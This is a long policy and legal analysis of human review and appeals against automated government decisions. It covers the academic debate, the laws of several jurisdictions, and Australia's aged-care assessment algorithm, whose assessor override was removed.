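Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and often make things worse when they step in. As a result, the policies make faulty systems look safe, so agencies can adopt them and leave the official who signed off on the decision to take the blame.

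Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human checks work, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case. Four years later, Green was still pointing to workload, saying in Hindi's *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

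The field studies are a partial reply, since admissions officers and child welfare staff did exercise judgment. Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns people who monitor a machine for mistakes. An appeals officer on a blind fresh review instead decides a claim on the file, as officials did before there were models. Those officials made plenty of errors, but they had no machine's answer to defer to. This second reply fails if the agency gives the officer only five minutes per claim.

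Green's demand for evidence seems right even if one disagrees with the rest of the argument. Yorke, whose public-services study did not observe any reviewers, similarly recommends that researchers test what reviewers decide in practice. Oversight also depends on which outputs reach the reviewers, as Yorke points out, so even an excellent appeals officer cannot help a carer who never appeals.

### How to make the review real

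The reviewer should decide the claim and write down her reasons before she sees the model's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases with an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. When the AI was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample. Deciding first therefore seems to reduce accuracy little when the AI is right. The reviewer can then read the model's reasons, and if she changes her mind she should say why.

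Keeping an appeal blind is hard. If only refused claimants can appeal, a reviewer knows that the model refused every file she receives, and the appellant's letter will probably quote the refusal. A clerk could pass on the new facts and arguments without the quotation, and the agency could mix appeals with new claims and claims that the model granted, so that the reviewer can't infer the first decision from receiving a file.

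Agreeing with the model should take as much writing as disagreeing with it. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, she should state which hours she counted, which she left out and under what rule, so that agreeing saves her no time. The agency can still investigate disagreements, as long as it also checks a sample of the cases where she agreed.

The official who hears the appeal needs the authority to grant the claim herself, ask for documents, speak to the claimant and depart from the model's instructions where they conflict with the law. She also needs enough time and a manager who does not rank officials by how many files they close. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises an experiment on recruiters and bankers for the European Commission, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the AI and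 data on their own performance.

The agency does not know the right answers to real appeals, so it has to plant files whose answers it does know. It could take them from the claims that experienced officials decided for its accuracy test. If it planted 40 wrong refusals among a reviewer's cases over several months, an official who works like the blind reviewer should correct about 30 of them, and one who defers half the time about 15. That gap is too wide to be luck. The set must also include right refusals, or an official who granted everything would get a perfect score. Wrong grants are rarer. Out of 40 right refusals, the first official would wrongly grant about six and the second about three, too few to tell them apart, so the agency would have to pool results over a longer period. Giving the same planted files to several officials would also show how far they disagree.

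### Huq's doubts about a human appeal

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a right to a human decision would often do more harm than good. His main argument is that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do, so a person who reviews a machine's output will correct some errors and create others, and may not correct more than they create. He cites studies in which probation officers who adjusted a risk score made its predictions less accurate.

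The example of the invented agency shows when he is right. If its blind official reviewed all 4,200 refusals, she would correct 450 wrong ones but also make 504 wrong grants. Because 86% of the refusals are right, the agency would end up with more errors than before, even though she is much better than the model at recognising a wrong refusal.

Appeals to a human reviewer help if they bring her a better mix of cases, but Huq doubts that they will. He imagines that people the machine refused correctly will appeal alongside those it refused wrongly, and that some of them will give false information. Whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth, education and social class than on the merits of the case. The reviewer then has to work to tell the valid appeals from the invalid ones, and money goes to people who don't qualify for it.

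With the rates above, corrections outnumber wrong grants as long as wrongly refused people are at least 12% more likely to appeal than rightly refused people. In the example they are four times as likely. If both groups appeal at the same rate, wrong grants slightly outnumber corrections, and Huq is correct. Deference doesn't change the 12% threshold, because it reduces corrections and wrong grants by the same proportion. The threshold is lower for an agency that considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong grant.

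The probation studies are also weaker evidence about appeals than they seem, because the officers were adjusting a forecast of future crime, usually from much the same information as the score. The carer's appeal is about whether she currently watches over her mother for eight hours, and she can supply evidence that the model never had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that comparisons of human and machine forecasts have mixed results and are hard to make fairly, partly because real judges and programs work from different information.

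Huq responds to the point about new evidence by arguing that benefits law often specifies in advance which facts count, so a claimant's unexpected reasons may be legally irrelevant. If the system keeps missing a fact that does count, Huq argues, the agency should add it to the system instead of correcting one person at a time. This is good advice for the outdated threshold, but it is less useful for a diary sheet that the scanner skipped, because redesigning the model would not recover the weekends recorded on it.

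Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision, which regulators would enforce through audits. In an essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he tests the idea on MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused unemployment claimants of fraud. About 85% of the 40,195 accusations it made by algorithm between 2013 and 2015 were false, compared with about 44% of those made when officials worked with the system. He takes this as a sign that involving people doesn't solve the problem, and asks whether any affordable system could have detected fraud reliably. But the rate of false accusations was roughly half as high when officials were involved, though they may have handled different cases.

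Other lawyers accept part of this. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's focus on the quality of decisions, whoever makes them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by additional or alternative means. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that system-wide regulation is not enough and that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure.

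The two sides are partly talking about different errors. An audit finds faults that affect many people, such as a model that never counts supervision as care. It will not notice that the carer's sheet is missing unless her file is in the sample, but she can point this out at once. An agency has reason to pay for both audits and appeals, and appeals give its auditors leads.

### Using people only on appeal

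Cohen and colleagues propose that the machine make every first decision and a person step in only when someone appeals. They contrast this with the common arrangement, in which an official approves each output. At Nevada's old rate of three hours a case, officials at the invented agency would need 30,000 hours to decide all 10,000 claims, but 1,800 to decide only the appeals.

There are other arguments besides cost for having a person hear appeals instead of taking part in the first decision. A person involved at the first stage can make the decision worse. Appellants may add information about their own cases that the model should use. Moral considerations get more attention in a few disputed cases than in thousands of routine ones, and appealing gives people some control over what happens to them.

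The proposal borrows several features from courts, including varying how closely the reviewer looks. She would check only for clear errors where the machine is likely to be better, as in spotting a mark on an X-ray, and would review the decision afresh where the question is whether the system is unfair or badly specified. This division works badly for the carer's claim. Adding up hours looks like a task for the machine, so the reviewer would look only for clear errors in the sum. The model added up the diary correctly, so she would uphold the refusal even though there was a mistake in the file.

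Sending similar appeals to one specialised team seems more useful, because the team might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single file. Cohen and colleagues mention a hospital program that used the cost of past care to estimate how ill patients were. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the program offered them less help, though the score in any one patient's file would have looked unremarkable.

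They also discuss limiting the number of appeals through fees, penalties for frivolous cases or a panel that chooses which appeals to hear. Such limits would hurt people with little money most, as Huq fears, so the researchers suggest free appeal assistants, similar to public defenders, and perhaps a reward for winning. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of combining people and machines, so they base the case for their design on reasoning and the analogy with courts.

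### Do people want an appeal only because machines make mistakes?

Huq suspects that the demand for human review, given its costs, is little more than an aesthetic preference. He adds that a hurried official who looks over your failings may be more humiliating than an impersonal machine. A 2026 experiment tested how much people value such procedures and whether they value them only for correcting errors.

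Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, a human review after rejection or an independent audit for bias. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how each one affected the chance that people would choose a system.

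A human review after rejection added 15.6 percentage points and an audit added 6.8. Having a person make the decision, with the AI only advising or screening, added 27.2, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which added 28.5. The value of an appeal stayed the same to within three percentage points across the range of error rates, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five as negligible. This suggests that people don't want an appeal only to correct mistakes, because it would then have been worth more when the system made more of them.

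They read this as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, for instance as a mark of respect. Other explanations fit too. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal against a very inaccurate system would work, and even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so an appeal always had errors to correct. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort. Unlike someone claiming a carer's payment, job seekers can apply elsewhere.

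The result means that a more accurate model probably won't make people content to lose the right to appeal. Respondents knew only that a human review was available, not how good it was, and this alone made them more likely to choose a system. An agency could therefore win the same approval with a reviewer who spends five minutes on each file and signs the refusal.

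## Which of the three routes the law allows

Some laws require a person to hear appeals against automated decisions, so an agency covered by them cannot rely only on a rerun or a second model. Brazil's law grants a review but does not specify who carries it out, and several newer rules require a person only under certain conditions. None of these laws mentions reruns, so whether one would be enough depends on what each law requires of the reviewer. Most of these rights also apply only if the first decision counts as automated.

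### When a decision counts as automated

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 clearly applies if the model refuses the carer's claim and software posts the letter.

If an official signs the letter, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the official did. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, places a decision outside the article if a person has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. The claimant then has no right to human intervention under Article 22, because the human review has already taken place, and has to rely on ordinary appeals.

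This gives an agency a reason to exaggerate what its officials do. In France, the Défenseur des droits (2025), a public body that handles complaints about public services, questioned how much people really contribute to decisions that agencies call "partially automated". According to a summary of the test by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, an official must take a "positive, concrete and significant action" based on the algorithm's result or alongside it.

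In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a customer's score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would be unable to explain the score to the customer, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have to.

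The ruling concerned two separate companies, and a court would have to extend it to cover a model and an official inside one agency. But if officials followed the model in nearly every case, their signatures would be weak evidence that a person had decided.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, avoids much of this problem. It covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, including by recommending or scoring. Adding a signature does not take a decision outside the law. Tools that only summarise, translate or draft material for a human reviewer are exempt, so an agency might still argue that its model drafts refusals rather than recommending them.

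In Finland, whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the official does with the draft. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software prepares some draft decisions and an officer handles them. The office does not class these as automated decisions under Finnish law.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

According to a summary by PANELFIT, an EU-funded data protection project, the EU regulators' guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new from the claimant.

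Colorado's law contains a fuller definition. The reviewer must be trained for the job, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. In the carer's case, that evidence is the diary, not the letter that summarises it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", and needs access to information about the output's intended use, its limits, the kinds of data used and the main factors behind it.

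California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar test. The reviewer has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The hypothetical official who upholds half the refusals without forming her own view would fail the Colorado test, and planted files could help the agency detect her. None of these definitions sets a minimum time for reviewing each file.

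These definitions also allow blind review, because neither fixes the order of the reviewer's work. California's reviewer has to analyse the output and Colorado's must have access to the factors behind it, which seems to conflict with blind review, but either reviewer could decide the claim before reading the model's answer.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", along with the rights to state their view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation responsible for the data, so its own staff can do the review. Rerunning the model or asking a second one does not count as human intervention.

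However, Article 22(3) covers only decisions that the organisation needs for a contract or that rest on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally rely on a third exception, for decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. PANELFIT treats human intervention as part of the minimum. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is more cautious, saying in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the measures "may include" it. The carer's right to human intervention therefore depends largely on national law.

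Finland's law is the clearest. Finlex (2003), the state's legal database, publishes the Administrative Procedure Act, to which Parliament added a chapter on automated decisions in 2023. An agency may automate a decision only if anyone it refuses can ask, free of charge, for any part of it to be corrected. This request, called a claim for rectification, goes to the same authority or to another that shares responsibility for the data. Under the Act, "A claim for rectification or a similar claim cannot be resolved automatically."

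The act also limits which first decisions software can make. If a claim needs case-specific judgment, an official has to make that judgment before software can conclude the case. The software must also follow rules the agency drew up beforehand. Hirvonen (2023) noted that the bill covered only "rule-based" automation. A Finnish agency therefore could not let a language model decide whether sitting with a confused parent is care. An official would decide that, and a program could then add up the hours and apply the threshold.

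French law has the same structure but looser wording. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, considered a law that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The challengers argued that agencies would give up their duty to assess each person's situation, and that self-learning algorithms might change their own rules so that nobody would know which rules had produced a decision.

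The court upheld the law because of its safeguards. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevents that explanation, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. The claimant must be able to appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying only on the algorithm. After that, a judge can review the decision and demand the algorithm's characteristics.

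The word "exclusively" leaves room for a French official to read the model's result, or even rerun the model, as long as something else contributes to the decision. An appeal decided by a second model alone would itself be a fully automated decision, and the claimant could demand an appeal against that one too. An agency might argue that a different model is not "the algorithm" in question, but it is hard to believe that the court meant to allow such a chain of appeals.

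Two of the court's other conditions affect language models more directly. First, an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, including health data. The carer's file describes her mother's condition, so a French agency probably could not let a model refuse this claim alone. Second, the agency must be able to explain, in intelligible detail, how it applied the algorithm to the person. Pinning the model's version addresses the worry about models that revise their own rules, but it does not explain why the model classed eight hours as company. The scope of these conditions is less settled than in Finland because, according to Lanna's *France* (2026), no French act defines an automated administrative decision.

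The EU's Digital Services Act applies a weaker version of the requirement to online platforms. When a user complains that a platform wrongly removed a post or suspended an account, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A model can handle most of each complaint as long as staff supervise it. The rule does not cover benefits agencies, but one that wanted to handle many appeals cheaply might see it as an example to follow.

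### Whether a rerun can come before the person

Article 22 does not prevent an agency from rerunning an appealed claim before an official opens the file. If the rerun grants the claim, the carer has no reason to insist on human review. If it refuses her again, she has lost a few seconds and keeps her right to human review, provided the agency tells her she still has it.

In Finland, software may not grant or reject a rectification claim, so an official would have to approve even a grant.

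A right to review by a person also prevents an agency from using reruns to choose who gets that review. Sending an official only the appeals granted at least once in five reruns would save most of her time, but the other appellants have the same right. The agency could still use the reruns to decide which files she reads first, as long as someone else sorts them and she does not learn the results.

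### Brazil's right to a review by nobody in particular

As enacted in 2018, Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. A presidential measure removed those words that December, before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the human reviewer, leaving the details to the data protection authority, which was to take account of an organisation's size and how much data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and the veto stood. The stated reasons were that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit analysis.

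People in Brazil can still request a review and ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. On the wording alone, a company could rerun its model and call the result a review, but a rerun fits the word "review" poorly because it doesn't examine the decision the person complained about. A second model that read the refusal and the person's objections would fit better, although earlier evidence suggests that showing it the refusal would make it less likely to correct the error.

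A Brazilian federal agency has less freedom than a company to choose among the routes. Under the general law on federal administrative procedure, an appeal goes first to the authority that made the decision and, if that authority does not change the decision within five days, to a higher one. The claimant's right to have a person review the decision can therefore come from ordinary administrative law even where data protection law no longer provides it.

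### Newer rules and proposals

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. People who receive a significant automated decision must be able to obtain human intervention, make representations and contest the decision. Unlike the safeguards in the EU's Article 22(3), these apply whichever legal basis the organisation relies on, so a British benefits agency would have to provide a person to intervene.

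The European Commission proposed a change in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the change as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposal dealt with when an organisation may automate a first decision and kept the right to human intervention in Article 22(3), so it would have changed little about appeals.

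Member states then objected. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, went to national delegations for discussion. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Article 22 changes from the draft. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposals on the EU's AI Act went ahead separately because that act's deadlines were closer. The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a review.

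In the United States, people who deal with government have an older protection. *Challenging the Machine*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, explains that the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires that people be able to contest many government decisions. Columbia University lecture slides on contestability describe the leading benefits case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, led by an impartial decision maker who had not taken part in the decision under review.

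A rerun would almost certainly fail that test, since the same model made the determination. A second model would not have taken part, but the judges in 1970 had no reason to ask whether a decision maker must be human. The case also concerned people already receiving payments, and the Court has not settled whether first-time applicants, like the carer, have the same protection.

A later ruling, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), made the required procedure depend on the person's interest, the risk of error together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. An agency that offered only a rerun might therefore have to defend its error rates in court. The invented agency's error rates would look poor, since a rerun corrects fewer than half as many wrong refusals as a blind official does.

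Federal agencies also follow memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies should offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, which leaves agencies some discretion. Officials can also waive the memo's requirements in particular cases. The memo is easier to change than a statute, and it replaced one that was only a year old.

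California's regulations apply to businesses, so they do not cover a benefits agency. Consumers can generally opt out of automated processing for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. A business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Rerunning the model does not replace either the opt-out or the human appeal. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

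Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, but repealed and replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law explicitly covers public benefits. Within 30 days of a refusal, the organisation must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, including the model's name and version number, which would help anyone testing the model's consistency.

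People can then ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* leaves out this qualification. It is unclear how it applies to a benefits office, because the office sells nothing and the law covers persons "doing business in Colorado". The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the right. A company might argue that reviewing small decisions by hand costs too much, but the qualification would at most excuse it from providing a human reviewer, and rerunning the model would still not count as human review.

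The carer could not sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually only after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start date.

Australia has no general rule on automated decisions yet, but the federal government moved in July 2026 to regulate them, with the Attorney-General in the lead, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The current rules are in individual acts, including those on aged care and disability support. In 2023 a royal commission on an unlawful debt-recovery scheme recommended a clear path for people to seek review, but did not specify that a person must carry out the review.

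### Four types of right to contest

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest along two axes, which helps explain why some of these laws leave room for a rerun and others do not. The first axis runs from rules to standards. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains that a contestation rule fixes details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves later decision makers to work out how. The second axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right gives people a way to complain, while a substantive one also gives them grounds on which they can win.

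Combining the axes gives four types. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a procedural standard, because it sets no deadline, form or grounds. Finland's chapter is closer to a procedural rule, since it specifies the cost, the scope of the correction and who handles it. US federal law on credit card billing is a substantive rule, because it defines what counts as a billing error and sets deadlines for the customer's complaint and the bank's reply. A substantive standard would give someone grounds, such as a right not to suffer an inaccurate decision, without specifying the process.

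Colorado's law mixes the types. The 30-day notice is a rule and "meaningful" review is a standard. The law also gives people a small substantive right to correct inaccurate personal data. The carer could use it to challenge the 24-hour figure, which came from a scan that skipped a sheet of her diary. But the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she would probably need the human review to challenge the model's classification of sitting with her mother as company.

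Benefit claimants often have substantive grounds already, because the law sets the conditions for the payment. The carer can argue that she provides 32 hours of care, which is above the threshold of 30. A rejected job applicant usually has no such entitlement, so a bare right to complain helps him less. The 2025 article argues that the organisation that runs the AI should also bear the burden of proof. In the carer's appeal, the agency would then have to show why the eight hours do not count.

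An agency can argue that a rerun satisfies a loosely worded standard, but Finland's single sentence on rectification leaves no room for that argument. However, a precise rule is easier to obey without giving appeals a real review, and an official who simply signs every refusal within the deadline may satisfy it.

The table applies these distinctions to each rule. "Rerun alone" means the model's second decision would settle the appeal without anyone looking at it.

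| Rule | Reviewer required | Would a rerun alone satisfy it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A person at the organisation; for decisions authorised by law, national law sets the safeguards | No | In force; the Council's February 2026 draft dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | A person at the same authority or one sharing responsibility for the data | No, even if it grants the claim | In force since May 2023 |
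| France, decision 2018-765 DC | The administration, not relying on the algorithm alone | No | Ruling of June 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervising, for complaints against platforms | No | In force |
| Brazil, LGPD, Article 20 | Not specified | Possibly, for a company | In force without the human reviewer |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person at the organisation | No | In force since February 2026 |
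| US, *Goldberg v. Kelly* | An impartial decision maker who took no part in the first decision | Almost certainly not | Ruling of 1970; covers stopped welfare payments |
| US memo M-25-21 | A person, where appropriate | No, where the review applies | Issued April 2025 for federal agencies |
| California regulations | A person with authority to overturn, if the business offers no opt-out | No | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
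| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A trained person, where commercially reasonable | No, where the review applies | Starts 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
| Australia, planned framework | Not settled | Not settled | Government moved to regulate in July 2026 |

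## Benefits systems and their appeals

Australia's federal Support at Home program pays for help such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their own homes for longer. A trained assessor interviews each person, and a computer program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) then determines how much funding they get. Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to change the result.

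### A formula that assessors cannot overrule

According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the assessor visits or phones, collects detailed information about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters it into the tool. An algorithm turns the answers into a funding class, and a separate one assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for help. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has told parliament that the system contains no artificial intelligence, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Whether or not the system counts as AI, the same answers always produce the same class, so a rerun can't help anyone who appeals.

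Suppose a formula gives points for difficulty with walking, memory and washing, and puts people with 10 to 14 points in class 3 and people with 15 to 19 in class 4. A woman scores 14. Her assessor thinks she needs class 4 because she has fallen twice on the way to the toilet at night, but the formula has no question about falls, so they don't affect her score. Her class can change only if one of her recorded answers changes. For example, if the assessor recorded that she washes without help, and a second visit shows that she can't, she gains two points and moves to class 4.

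The assessor can't change the class, but she could record the woman's memory as slightly worse than it is to get the class she thinks is right. If assessors did this, the records would hide their disagreement with the formula, and the department would later refine the formula using answers that assessors had altered.

A formula gives the same result every time it is run on the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Sending out a second assessor is therefore a little like rerunning a language model, except that the variation comes from the person who collects the facts. The tool draws on 11 validated instruments, which are questionnaires and tests, such as a short memory check. According to an article in Aged Care Insite, each has its own error rate and the errors compound. If every instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent,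 all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments. This calculation overstates the problem, because assessors use several of the instruments only when a person meets set criteria, and one wrong answer need not change the person's class.

### How the override disappeared

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) has released documents about the change under freedom of information law. The department tried out the tool in 2023, collecting 22,002 assessments, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding assessments. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding directly. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision maker. At that point, the department had not decided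 how much of the final say a person would keep.

The trial collected little data on some measures. Under 3% of assessments included the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also did very few of the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to do them.

The department was due to send out a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect. The manual limited overrides to residential care and short-term services, such as restorative and end-of-life care. Assessors were no longer to use the override to move someone between classes of ongoing home support, for example from class 3 to class 4. In its talking points, the department said the change was for consistent and equitable outcomes, and stressed that assessors still exercise clinical judgment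 when they fill in the tool.

The legal basis for the ban is hard to find. In a March 2026 speech, Senator Paul Scarr traced the ban to page 37 of a user guide, which cites a rule that does not mention overriding (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). Scarr sits on the committee that examined the rules and had heard nothing there about such a ban. The department says the Act requires classification decisions to follow the methods that the rules prescribe. Both accounts can be true. If the prescribed method is the algorithm, and the rules provide for no exceptions, then an assessor has no power to make one. Senators could therefore read the rules without realising that they removed the assessor's judgment.

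This also limits what a human appeal can do. According to the department's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, an internal reviewer can uphold, change or replace a decision. If the same rules bind the reviewer, however, she can change the class only by changing the answers, because she has no authority over the formula. A claimant whose answers were all correct would therefore lose, no matter how careful the reviewer was.

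### What the review figures can and cannot tell

By early June 2026, according to Liao, people had made 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. SBS News gives 178 for that year and dates the 989 to March. The department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
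| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not covered by the reported breakdown | 65 | 11% |

The reversal rate depends on which requests count as decided. Of all the requests the department closed, 22% succeeded, but that total includes withdrawn requests and requests from people who had no right to ask, which are not evidence of whether the decision was right. Of the 224 requests that ended with the decision either affirmed or changed, 59% changed it. Including the 65 unexplained requests would put the rate between 46%, if all of them were affirmations, and 68%, if all were changes. A person who got a decision on the merits therefore had about an even chance or better of having the original decision changed.

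The reversal rate also rose over time. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that, as of an earlier Senate hearing, the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed 24 of those decisions, or 13%. If both counts use the same definition, the next 425 closures included 108 changes, or 25%. Requests that are withdrawn or fail on standing probably close quickly, while changing a decision may require another assessment. A reversal rate published in the first months of a new system will therefore tend to make the system look better than it is.

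The 215 withdrawals matter, but nobody can interpret them without knowing the reasons. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they needed. Others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. If the 989 requests date from March, 383 of them were still open about two months later, a long wait for someone who is very old and needs help washing.

Greg Pugh, the department official in charge of home support, told senators that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since 1 November and that only 0.5% of people had requested a review, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. That share is at least five times the previous year's, which was below 0.1% of over 200,000 assessments. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the assessments are accurate. The success rate among appeals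 is also a poor guide to how many other assessments are wrong, since the people with the clearest errors have the most reason to appeal. Some decisions may also change on review because the person has declined since the assessment, not because it was wrong.

### Wrong answers or a wrong formula

The department and its critics disagree about where the errors come from. When newspapers reported results that families called cruel, the department blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had missed the point. If the department is right, the errors come from wrong facts in the file, and a second assessment is a good form of appeal. The 132 changed decisions would then show that the review works.

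In April 2026 the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers that the tool and algorithm don't capture frailty well enough, although frailty is the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death among older people. It added that they miss early nutritional risks, too often overlook poor sight and hearing, and don't screen properly for elder abuse. A second assessor who asked the same questions would repeat these errors.

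Evidence from motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses people, supports the doctors' view. The tool repeatedly failed to identify people with the disease as urgent cases, and on 3 June the government announced a priority assessment pathway for them. If careless assessors had caused the problem, the natural remedy would have been to retrain them. The government instead took one group of patients out of the ordinary queue, which helps them but does nothing for people with other fast-moving illnesses.

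Nobody knows how often the tool gives a wrong result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. But according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one. Officials have cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 as evidence of careful development, while critics have called the algorithm untested. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, which explains how both sides can make their claims.

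The department could measure the errors fairly cheaply. For a random sample of assessments, it could ask the assessor to write down her own choice of class before she sees the tool's answer. If the two nearly always matched, the argument for an override would weaken. If assessors chose a higher class than the tool did for most frail people, the department would know what to fix. Overrides also provide this kind of evidence, since each one leaves a record of a disagreement. By restricting them, the department cut off a main source of evidence about its formula.

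### From a Senate bill to exceptional circumstances

Since 29 June 2026, a reviewer has been able to send an assessment back to the assessor if it contains a clear input error. This is the narrowest form of remittal, and it covers only the kind of error that the department had accepted all along.

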